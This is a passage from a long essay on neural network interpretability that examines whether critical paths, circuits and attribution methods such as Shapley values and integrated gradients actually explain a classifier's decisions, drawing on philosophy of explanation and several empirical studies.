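Neural networks provide an unusually good argument for the epistemic view. Nobody has a complete record of a brain, but anyone with a classifier's weights has its whole mechanism. Interpretability researchers still have work to do once they have the weights, so the mechanism alone doesn't fully explain the network's decisions. The epistemic view also accounts for simplification. Every useful explanation omits a great deal, and what it should omit depends on who is asking, whereas a mechanism can't omit any part of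 itself. Someone who holds this view can still demand that an explanation be true.

Understanding can be more than a feeling. Kästner and Crook suggest that grasping an element of a system means being able to use it, for example to draw inferences or make decisions. Someone with the sheepdog list can infer that switching off the listed channels will probably change the label, but not much else. So the survey's objection is strong on the epistemic view, and would be even if the method had selected exactly the right channels. The objection is weaker for people who need to know little. Kästner and Crook treat opacity as relative to a person's interests and knowledge, and an engineer who wants to make the network smaller may need to know only which channels are dispensable.

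On the ontic view the same objection fails, because a channel can cause something without having a name. Defenders of unlabelled paths then have to show that the path is the mechanism. Reproducing the network's top prediction with the selected channels, some of them amplified, doesn't show this, because the other channels may have contributed to the original decision, and labels wouldn't reveal whether they did.

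Labels may still matter on the ontic view if the network works by representing things. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that state stands for. The sheepdog list names vehicles but not their contents. They argue that contents make sense of how vehicles affect one another. If they are right, a full description of a mechanism that identifies dogs by representing their ears has to mention ears. One could reply that the arithmetic runs on the vehicles alone, and that no number in the network would change if nobody ever mentioned ears. Philosophers of mind have long argued about whether contents belong to the mechanism or only to our description of it, and neural networks don't obviously make the question easier.

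Williams and colleagues also note that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" for any pattern of activations inside a network, whatever its role. In these terms, the survey's verdict is that a critical path is a representation only in this loose sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a channel to represent ears, its activations must carry information about ears, the network must use that information, and inserting activations from a picture with ears while the network processes a picture without them must be able to mislead it. The experiments on critical paths come closest to testing whether the network uses the information, but they removed whole channels rather than the information about any particular thing.

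### One photograph or the whole network

Labelling the channels wouldn't answer Kästner and Crook's objection to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop a separate method for each situation and each kind of user. Such methods can show which features of an input influenced one result. They don't show how the system works as a whole, so they are of little use for predicting what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.

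One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a piece of paper with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important pixels would have correctly highlighted the paper, but it wouldn't have explained why CLIP relied on the writing. The researchers found the explanation in neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew this, they could predict how CLIP would classify other objects with other labels.

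A critical path for the apple might well have included those neurons, but a list of channel numbers wouldn't have shown that they respond to words. Even with labels, a path for one apple would give only a hint of the general weakness. Kästner and Crook recommend a slower kind of research, which they compare to biology. Scientists would coordinate many methods to find out a network's functional organization, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. Kästner and Crook would still keep the piecemeal methods, which they consider often sufficient when little is at stake and which need fewer resources.

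The curve detectors show that such research can succeed on a small scale. By Rabiza's figures, the curve circuit covers about 1% of InceptionV1's 5 to 6 million parameters. It lies in the early layers of the 22-layer network, where the patterns are simplest. This is weak evidence that researchers can understand a whole network. Rabiza suspects that small, local mechanisms may be the most this approach can find, as in neuroscience.

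Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and researchers who study networks can likewise choose parts that suit their purpose. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, channels are acceptable parts for building paths, but the sheepdog list falls short because it supports only a narrow kind of intervention and hardly any prediction.

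### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on both the ontic and the epistemic view. They focus on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to uncover the causal mechanisms inside trained networks, and propose that an explanation in this field is valid if it meets four conditions. It must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network and not the software around it. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities. It must be causal-mechanistic, with a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable.

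The bare path meets the model-level condition. It is also falsifiable, because a researcher can switch off the channels and see whether the label changes. The channels are real entities, but the gates aren't part of the original network, so a gate of 1.3 describes something the researcher added. The path clearly fails the causal-mechanistic condition, because a list of channels has no steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its activations at each layer also match the model's. If we treat the gated network as the explanation, the path was selected for behavioural faithfulness, because training rewards only matching outputs. Most of the gated network's channels are near zero, including many that were presumably active in the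 full network. A typical critical path therefore can't be very explanatorily faithful, even if everything on it did matter.

An explanation can be valid without anyone understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider understanding when they ask which valid explanations are good. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to do with it. They also connect understanding with compression, which means using regularities in many observations to state them briefly, but they note that a zip file isn't easier to understand than the document inside it. The sheepdog list, which specifies which 13.5% of 4,000 channels are on the path, is also compact. If the reader already has the network, the list takes only about 2,300 bits, which is less than 300 characters of ordinary text. But it is nearly useless to a reader who wants to know why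 the answer was "sheepdog".

In *Evaluating Explanations*, they assemble a longer set of "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They want a way to choose between rival accounts, having seen two research teams publish incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Some of the virtues have formulas. Co-explanation, for instance, measures how much an explanation $E$ gains by accounting for several observations together:

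$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of 0.5 but implies that they will happen together or not at all. The probability of both is then 0.5, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm, about 0.69, measures co-explanation. For a single observation, the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm is zero. A path trained on one photograph therefore can't have any co-explanation, however well anyone labels it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations in general poorly on co-explanation and the related virtue of unification, because researchers usually study each circuit by itself.

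Another virtue gives a less expected result. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve them. They define such an explanation as a local maximum of

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}.$$

This is very close to what Wang and colleagues optimize. Lowering their loss means raising a log-probability minus a penalty for open gates. If that penalty is an acceptable measure of complexity, a path whose gates have settled counts as hard to vary, even though nobody knows what any of its channels does. There can also be more than one local maximum. So this formula, at least, doesn't capture what a path alone lacks as an explanation.

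### Can people understand what networks learn?

To want explanations that are both accurate and understandable is to hope that networks contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, within some class of complexity. The strong form replaces "most" with "all". But a network might rely heavily on what they call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. An explanation in terms of the network's own concepts would then be accurate but useless to people.

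Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. Their argument shows that the principle matters to the field, but needing an assumption isn't evidence that it's true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do argue for a related claim, adapting an argument from the debate about whether scientific theories are true. Networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. This would be a miracle, the argument goes, if their internal structure didn't correspond at least roughly to structure in the world. If so, a network contains something worth finding, but the world may have many regularities for which people have no concepts. They also discuss the idea that all sufficiently good learners converge on the same concepts. This would help if those were human concepts, but they cite evidence that humans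 and machines don't necessarily share concepts at present.

Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect networks to have structure so alien that humans are fundamentally unable to grasp it. They point out that biologists have repeatedly found ways to describe unfamiliar and complicated systems, inventing new concepts when they needed them. They add that patterns within a network often recur, which makes it less complex than its number of parameters suggests. Researchers can also perform any experiment they like on a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

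This argument from past success has some force. It is stronger evidence that researchers will understand some of a network than that they will understand most of it, because the history of biology mainly records what biologists managed to explain. Kästner and Crook themselves grant that neuroscientists still lack a comprehensive account of the brain after decades of effort. Rabiza is more cautious, and warns that methods for explaining AI often find subtle features that humans may be unable to understand.

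The principle would also be hard to refute, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the "class of complexity" to future work. A defender could always say that a baffling network falls outside it. They suggest that an understandable explanation should be relatively short, perhaps with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters, but this condition allows very different lengths. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation as long as the square root of that number would have about 418,000 characters, the length of a book. Raising the number to the power 0.9 also meets the condition, but gives about 13 billion characters, more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

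Zhang and colleagues make a smaller version of the same assumption in their survey. They say that a critical path becomes a local explanation once someone assigns meanings to its nodes, which takes for granted that the 500 or so channels have meanings to assign.

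## Does the selected path show what the network did?

Describing a channel helps explain a decision only if the channel took part in that decision. Distillation Guided Routing looks for channels that can reproduce the label when most of the others are turned down close to zero, but turning channels down changes the input to later layers. Khakzar and colleagues argue that the selected path may therefore include neurons that did nothing when the network originally classified the photograph.

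### Two routes to the same answer

A network with four neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the two neurons in the first layer have activations $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. The second layer computes

$$b_1 = \text{ReLU}(a_1), \qquad b_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - 2a_1),$$

and the output is $b_1 + b_2$. In the real run, $b_1$ is 1. The sum for $b_2$ is 1 − 2 = −1, so $b_2$ is dead. The output of 1 comes entirely from $a_1$ by way of $b_1$.

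| Switched off | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you switch off $a_1$, the sum for $b_2$ rises from −1 to 1. Now $b_2$ is active and the output is still 1, so $a_2$ and $b_2$ are sufficient. But $b_2$ added nothing in the real run, and $a_2$ has no other connection to the output. Explaining the output by $a_2$ and $b_2$ would therefore describe a computation that the network could have performed but didn't. Even an accurate label for $b_2$, such as "fin detector", wouldn't make the explanation true.

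A test of necessity can fail here too. Switching off $a_1$ leaves the output unchanged, so the test would rule out the neuron that produced it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a second would have produced it if the first had been absent. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability methods based on switching components off systematically miss redundant causes, which are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks. The result also depends on where the researcher intervenes. Switching off $b_1$ instead of $a_1$ reduces the output to zero, because $a_1$ still keeps $b_2$ inactive.

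### Dead neurons on the path

Khakzar and colleagues treat a positive activation as a sign that some feature is present in the picture, and a zero as a sign that it is missing. They then prove that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero. For neuron $j$ in a layer of $N$ neurons, the Shapley value is

$$\sum_C \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[\Phi(C \cup \{j\}) - \Phi(C)\big],$$

where $C$ runs over every possible set of the other neurons in the layer. $\Phi(C)$ is the network's output when the neurons in $C$ keep their activations and the rest of the layer is at zero. The fraction weights each set so that the whole sum is an average. To remove a neuron is to set it to zero, but a dead neuron is at zero already. The next layer therefore receives the same numbers with or without it, every bracket is zero, and so is the sum.

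The proof is short because it relies mostly on the choice of zero to represent absence. It shows that a dead neuron added nothing to the output, but the fact that it was dead may still help explain the decision. Suppose a neuron lowers the score for "tench" whenever it detects legs. The network may then have answered "tench" partly because this neuron detected no legs. The survey's rules can mention absent features, but a path selected by contribution can never include the neuron that would have detected them.

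Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that deliberately looks for irrelevant paths, to show that pruning a real network can select neurons that were dead before pruning. An ordinary greedy algorithm would score each neuron by activation times gradient and remove the lowest scorers first, starting with the dead neurons, which score zero. The altered version skips neurons that score zero and removes the lowest scorer among the rest, then recalculates the scores and repeats until the path is small enough. Each removal should have little effect on the output, but it can activate dead neurons, which may then remain on the final path.

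Khakzar and colleagues ran several methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and examined the 10% of neurons that each method ranked highest. For the deliberately bad algorithm, about 69% of these neurons had been dead in the original run. Because that algorithm was designed to fail, this result shows only that the pruning objective permits such paths. More importantly, about 8% of the neurons selected by Distillation Guided Routing had been dead with its published setting, in which every gate starts at 1. Random starting values between 0 and 1 gave worse results.

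The four-neuron network suggests why the starting value matters. If all the gates start at 1, changes to the gates on $a_2$ and $b_2$ have no effect on the output, so the penalty closes them and leaves the path that the network used. If instead the gate on $a_1$ starts at 0.2 and the gate on $a_2$ at 0.9, the sum for $b_2$ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so $b_2$ is active before training begins. If the gates on $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equal, the quickest way to raise the output back to 1 includes closing the gate on $a_1$ further, so training moves towards the path that the network never used.

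Khakzar and colleagues conclude that paths from gates that start at 1 still roughly contain the critical neurons, and they think this explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful paths. Khakzar and colleagues' experiments are therefore strong evidence against sufficiency as a criterion, but much weaker evidence against the paths Wang and colleagues published.

It is also hard to judge those paths from the 8% figure. Khakzar and colleagues write the method with one gate per neuron, whereas the original has one per channel, and a channel is dead only if it is zero at every position in the picture. More importantly, a small share of the neurons could account for much of the answer or almost none of it. One could test this by holding all the originally dead neurons at zero and checking whether the path still produces the label. In the small example, holding $b_2$ at zero leaves the false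 path with an output of zero. Khakzar and colleagues count the dead neurons but don't report such a test.

### Amplified channels and hidden pathways

Gates above 1 can activate dead neurons in later layers even if nothing is removed. Suppose the second layer also contained $b_3 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - 1.5)$, which is dead when $a_2$ is 1. A gate of 2 on $a_2$ would raise $b_3$ to 0.5. A gate on $b_3$ itself couldn't activate it, because any multiple of zero is zero.

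Amplifying some channels to make up for missing ones may restore the right total for the next layer, but it gives the amplified channels values they never had on that photograph. Wang and colleagues exclude negative gates to avoid changing the activations drastically, but a positive gate of up to 10 can also change them drastically.

Researchers who study language models have run into the same difficulty with other methods. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour when an intervention activates it. They construct a small network in which a positive score means class A. Natural examples of A score 0.25 or 0.5, and examples of B score zero. They then add the average difference between the two classes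 to the activations of a B example, a common way of testing whether that difference encodes the class. The score rises to 0.5 and the network answers A, as expected if the difference encodes the class. But the whole score comes from a neuron that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know when an intervention relied on one. One of their interventions learns which part of an activation to swap between two prompts so that the model changes its answer. They tested it on a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of the intervention's successes. Researchers similarly train control gates to produce a particular output,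 and this training does not discourage the use of a hidden pathway that produces it.

Liu and Chen found much less of this in models they hadn't modified. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one task, but only when they kept the intervention out of the part of the activation known to carry the answer. Their check also misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The problem does occur, but how often depends on the network and the intervention, and neither paper measures it for critical paths.

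### Giving credit for the original run

Khakzar and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring neurons in the original run. They score each neuron either by multiplying its activation by its gradient or by using integrated gradients, which they use to approximate the Shapley value.

In the small example, a slight increase in $a_1$ raises $b_1$ by the same amount and leaves $b_2$ at zero, so the gradient for $a_1$ is 1. A slight increase in $a_2$ changes nothing. Activation times gradient therefore gives $a_1$ a score of 1 and $a_2$ a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradients as both activations rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, the sum for $b_2$ is $\alpha - 2\alpha = -\alpha$, so $b_2$ stays at zero and the scores are again 1 and 0.

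Exact Shapley values, by contrast, average each neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons can be added. If $a_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $a_2$ adds nothing. If $a_2$ comes first, it activates $b_2$ and accounts for the whole increase. Each of the two therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2.

| Rule | Credit to $a_1$ | Credit to $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when the neuron is removed | 0 | 0 |
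| Activation times gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that Shapley values of this kind depend only on states in which each component is fully present or fully absent. Here, one of those states has $a_2$ present without $a_1$, which never occurred in the real run. Integrated gradients don't use any state in which one component is fully present and another is fully absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as a rule that divides a total along one fixed route, whereas the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the components could be added.

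In this example, activation times gradient and integrated gradients both identify the neuron that produced the output, but the exact quantities they are meant to approximate, the effect of removal and the Shapley value, do not. Khakzar and colleagues justify the Shapley value as the only rule that satisfies a certain list of desirable axioms. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that researchers apply the Shapley value to models in many ways, with very different results, and argue that this makes its uniqueness meaningless. A choice between the rules needs some other justification, such as how faithfully each rule describes the original run.

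Even integrated gradients can credit the wrong neuron. Suppose we add a bias of 0.5, so that $b_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - 2a_1 + 0.5)$. In the real run the sum for $b_2$ is −0.5, so $b_2$ is still dead and the output is still 1. But as $a_1$ and $a_2$ rise together from zero to their real values, $b_2$ is active for the first half of the increase. The gradient for $a_1$ is −1 in the first half and 1 in the second, which averages to 0. The gradient for $a_2$ is 1 and then 0, which averages to 0.5. So $a_2$ gets all the credit, although its only connection to the output was dead in the real run. Activation times gradient still gives $a_1$ a score of 1 and $a_2$ a score of 0. The proof about dead neurons shows that $b_2$ can't be on the selected path, but it doesn't rule out an active neuron whose credit came through $b_2$.

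The credit of zero for $a_1$ is the sum of a contribution of 1 through $b_1$ and a contribution of −1 through $b_2$. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) score whole paths from input to output to reveal such cancellations. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they examined a neuron that was highly active on images of a three but contributed little to the score for "three". They scored all 16,384 paths from it through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative contributions that largely cancelled. A ranking of single neurons would put this one near the bottom, even though much of the network's computation passes through it. However, their scores also come from integrated gradients, so they can include contributions from neurons that were active only at points between the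 baseline and the real activations.

### Pictures from the selected paths

Khakzar and colleagues also examined what information each path holds. They restricted VGG-16 to a path and adjusted the pixels of an image to maximize the network's response. For the class "fig", the full network produced generic features of figs. Using only the neurons that were active on a photograph containing figs produced something like that photograph, and using only the top 2% of neurons by contribution produced mainly the figs in it. Most paths from pruning methods produced images that looked like noise, but paths found with gates that started at 1 were again an exception.

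Some of the resemblance to the photograph is to be expected. Each neuron in a convolutional layer corresponds to a position in the picture, so a list of the active neurons already contains a lot of information about where things were. The narrowing from the whole scene to the figs is better evidence, because the selection rule had to separate the fruit from its surroundings.

They also looked at which neuron in the last convolutional layer each method ranked highest for a photograph of a bird. With either contribution rule, the top neuron responded to features of a bird's eye. With gates that started at 1, it responded to feathers. The other pruning methods picked neurons with no evident connection to the picture. This evidence comes from a few images judged by eye, but it agrees with the counts of dead neurons.

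### From the path to a heat map

Khakzar and colleagues use the selected path to find out which pixels mattered. They let the neurons on the path respond to changes in the photograph and freeze every other neuron at its value from the original run. The neurons on the path keep all their original inputs, so no dead neuron becomes active. They then calculate how strongly the output responds to each pixel through the path alone. They call this the pathway gradient and use it to produce a heat map.

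They prove that the partly frozen network is locally linear, meaning that it computes a single linear function for all images close enough to the photograph. The gradient is then constant in that neighbourhood, whereas in a full network it can change abruptly. The argument rests on the distance from the photograph to the nearest point at which some neuron would switch on or off. For a neuron with the sum $z$ before ReLU, this distance is

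$$\frac{|z|}{\lVert \nabla_x z \rVert},$$

the size of the sum divided by how steeply it changes with the input. Every neuron on the path is active, so its $z$ is above zero and so is the distance. In the original small example, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ as the inputs, $b_2$ would switch on at a distance of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. If the path consists of $a_1$ and $b_1$, then $b_2$ is frozen and the nearest switch is that of $b_1$, at a distance of 1.

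This result is little evidence that the path is the right one, because it holds for any set of active neurons, including those that had no influence on the answer. A full ReLU network is also linear in some neighbourhood of almost every input, since a neuron's sum is hardly ever exactly zero, so the path's advantage over it is limited. Freezing neurons can enlarge the neighbourhood, as it does in the example, but the proof sets no minimum size.

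Khakzar and colleagues tested the heat maps in three ways. In the first test, they replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and checked whether the maps changed. Some popular methods produce nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one, so their maps can't explain what the network learned. The pathway gradient passed this test.

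The second test, input degradation, removes the pixels that the map marks as least important and measures how much the output changes. If the map is good, removing many of these pixels should have little effect. But the output may also change because the network wasn't trained on images with holes. The third test, remove and retrain, addresses this by removing the pixels marked as most important and training the network again on the altered images. If accuracy hardly falls, the pixels the map highlighted weren't necessary.

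The scores below are areas under the resulting curves, and lower is better. The pathway gradient here uses paths selected by integrated gradients. GradCAM is an older method that combines the channel maps of a late layer into a heat map, without selecting a path.

| Test and dataset | Integrated gradients on pixels | GradCAM | Pathway gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input degradation, CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
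| Input degradation, Birdsnap | 0.090 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Input degradation, ImageNet | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Remove and retrain, CIFAR-10 | 0.741 | 0.584 | 0.574 |
| Remove and retrain, Birdsnap | 0.242 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

Scoring neurons works far better than scoring pixels with the same rule. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because pixels form objects as a group. Removing one pixel from a bird barely changes the network's output, so a method that scores pixels one at a time gives them all too low a score, while a neuron responds to a whole group of pixels at once.

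The pathway gradient performs about as well as GradCAM. Smoothing the maps gives the pathway gradient a small lead in the retraining test, from 0.574 to 0.524 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.099 to 0.090 on Birdsnap. Its maps are also much finer than GradCAM's, which is useful in itself.

Khakzar and colleagues take these results to confirm that their paths correspond to the critical features of the input. GradCAM does about as well without a path, which weakens this inference. A more direct check would have applied the same freezing procedure to an equally large random set of active neurons, or to the paths from gates that started at 1. Khakzar and colleagues dismiss the use of pruned paths for heat maps as senseless, though by their own account the paths from gates that started at 1 are mostly sound. The paths used for the heat maps are also larger than those in the earlier experiments, and for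 ResNet-50 they keep 30% of the neurons.

Selection by contribution ties the path to the photograph, because every neuron on it was active in the original run. The pruning objective can't guarantee that. But the path no longer has to produce the answer alone. The frozen network reproduces the original output exactly, but so would a network with any other set of neurons frozen at their original values.

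The repair doesn't resolve the survey's objection, because the neurons on the path still have no descriptions. The heat map used in place of descriptions is a form of attribution, which a viewer still has to interpret. If the map highlights a bird's eye, the viewer can see that the network used that part of the image, but not whether it relied on the eye's colour, its roundness or its contrast with the surrounding feathers.

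## Could another path explain the decision equally well?

Even if every channel in a path contributed to the original decision, a different set of channels may meet the same conditions. Those conditions would then give no reason to call either set the explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the usual tests.

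### Where the computation is, and what it is

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into two parts, and a critical path alone supplies only the first. The first part is a location, which they call a circuit. It consists of some of the network's neurons and connections, and leads from the inputs to the output. The second part is an algorithm, together with a translation of each neuron's activation into a step of that algorithm.

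The main example is exclusive or (XOR), a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Some researchers find a circuit before they interpret it, an order that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". A circuit passes their test if it still gives the right output for every input after they delete every other neuron and connection. They then look for a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to describe each neuron, and translate the neurons' activations into logical values. Applying the gate to the earlier neurons' values must give the same result as translating the activation that the network computes for the neuron.

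Other researchers work in the opposite order, first proposing an algorithm and then searching the network for neurons that carry out its steps. They test the match with intervention interchange accuracy. Suppose the network computes XOR, and one neuron is meant to hold the answer to "are both inputs 1?". You run the network on (1, 1), record the neuron's activation, and insert it while the network processes (1, 0). In the algorithm, changing this answer from no to yes turns the output from 1 to 0, so the network's output should change too. XOR has four possible inputs, which makes 16 pairs to test, and a proposed location passes only if the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 for every intermediate step.

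### How many candidates passed

| Search | Candidates that passed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit first | Circuits with an interpretation, in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Locations for two proposed algorithms | 159 |

Both proposed algorithms fitted the network, each in several places, which is surprising because only seven of its neurons compute anything.

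Some of the candidates hardly differ, though. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity, and four of them fitted, in 12 arrangements. Two of the four are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The steps of the second formula are the steps of the first with yes and no exchanged, and they sit in the same neurons. The remaining two formulas compute XOR or its opposite at an intermediate step and then add a check that can't change the result. So the four algorithms are arguably one. The disagreement about location is more substantial, since either of two neurons passes as the place where the network computes "at least one".

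The disagreements from the circuit-first search are harder to dismiss. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations. In 12 of them, one first-layer neuron means "not both" and its neighbour means "neither", and in the other 12 the two meanings are swapped. This is possible because the first neuron's activation is presumably highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. The neuron means "not both" if the cutoff between no and yes is near zero, and "neither" if the cutoff is 0.32. A label that gave the number of inputs equal to 1 would cover both readings, but it would need three values, and a logic gate allows only two. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from the vocabulary that Méloux and colleagues chose. But anyone who follows the survey's advice and assigns meanings to the nodes of a path also has to choose a vocabulary, and two people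 could give the same neuron different labels that both pass the test.

Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tried only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

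They did find fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. A network with more to learn has less spare capacity. An image classifier with 1,000 classes has a lot to learn, but it is also vastly larger than these networks, so the experiments don't show which effect is stronger. In one bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these also works for the whole network if the earlier layers are left intact.

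A critical path has to pass a much easier test than these circuits do, because it only has to reproduce one label for one photograph. Any circuit that is right on every input is also right on that one, so testing on a single input rules out none of those circuits and may let in others. The adjustable gates add more candidates. Khakzar and colleagues got different paths from different starting values, as one would expect if many paths qualify.

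### Rival circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task in a language model. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits, which grows so quickly with the size of the network that many of them must produce almost the same output. If the decision has some margin, the remaining differences are too small to change it. In VGG-16, for example, the number of ways to choose 13.5% of 4,000 channels has nearly 700 digits. This doesn't prove that another path could explain the decision on a given photograph equally well, but it would be surprising if only one of those sets of channels could reproduce the label.

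Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how common rival explanations of a decision are within small groups of neurons. The study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers changed the language model Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz tested three smaller models on about ten similar two-step questions each, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For every question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 subsets, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a question about the first step alone (whose answer is "France").

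When the whole group of neurons changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model only slightly favored the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two sets of cases after seeing some of the results.

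The search covered only 12 neurons per question, so it would have missed any alternative subsets elsewhere in the model. These subsets also changed an answer, whereas a critical path has to preserve one. Confidence presumably has the opposite effect for critical paths, because a label with a wide margin can stay the same under more kinds of pruning.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

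In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar embarrassments from research on neural networks, in which a method produces a plausible explanation of a network whose weights are random:

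- Some saliency maps still look sensible after researchers scramble the weights.
- Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some piece of information off a network's activations, succeed on random networks.
- Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of learned features, find features in random language models that seem to have meanings.
- Circuit searches and methods that match a network to an algorithm can also succeed on random networks.

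The evidence against circuit explanations is weaker than the rest. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Those networks do compute the gate, whereas the salmon wasn't judging emotions, so an explanation of how they compute it isn't obviously a false alarm.

The paper proposes a statistical test. You apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with randomized weights, and give each resulting explanation a score $T$ for how well it fits. If there are $B$ random copies, the p-value is

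$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}.$$

If four of 99 random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. A small p-value means that random networks rarely yield such a good explanation.

In one demonstration, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 20 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. With 20 copies, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and if even one copy does as well as the trained model, it rises to 0.095, above the usual limit of 0.05. The small number of copies may therefore partly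 explain the negative result for film reviews.

One way to test a critical path would be to randomize VGG-16's weights many times and run Distillation Guided Routing on the same photograph in each copy. The method would return a path every time, because it only needs a network's own output to imitate and falls back on the whole network if nothing smaller works. Finding a path is therefore not evidence of anything, and comparing the trained network with the random ones requires a score on which the random ones could do badly. Path size would be a poor score, because a random network might give nearly the same probabilities for every photograph, and very few channels could be enough to reproduce them. A better score would be how much more damage it does to switch off the critical channels than to switch off an equal number of others. Khakzar and colleagues tested their method on randomized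 weights, but they compared heat maps, not paths.

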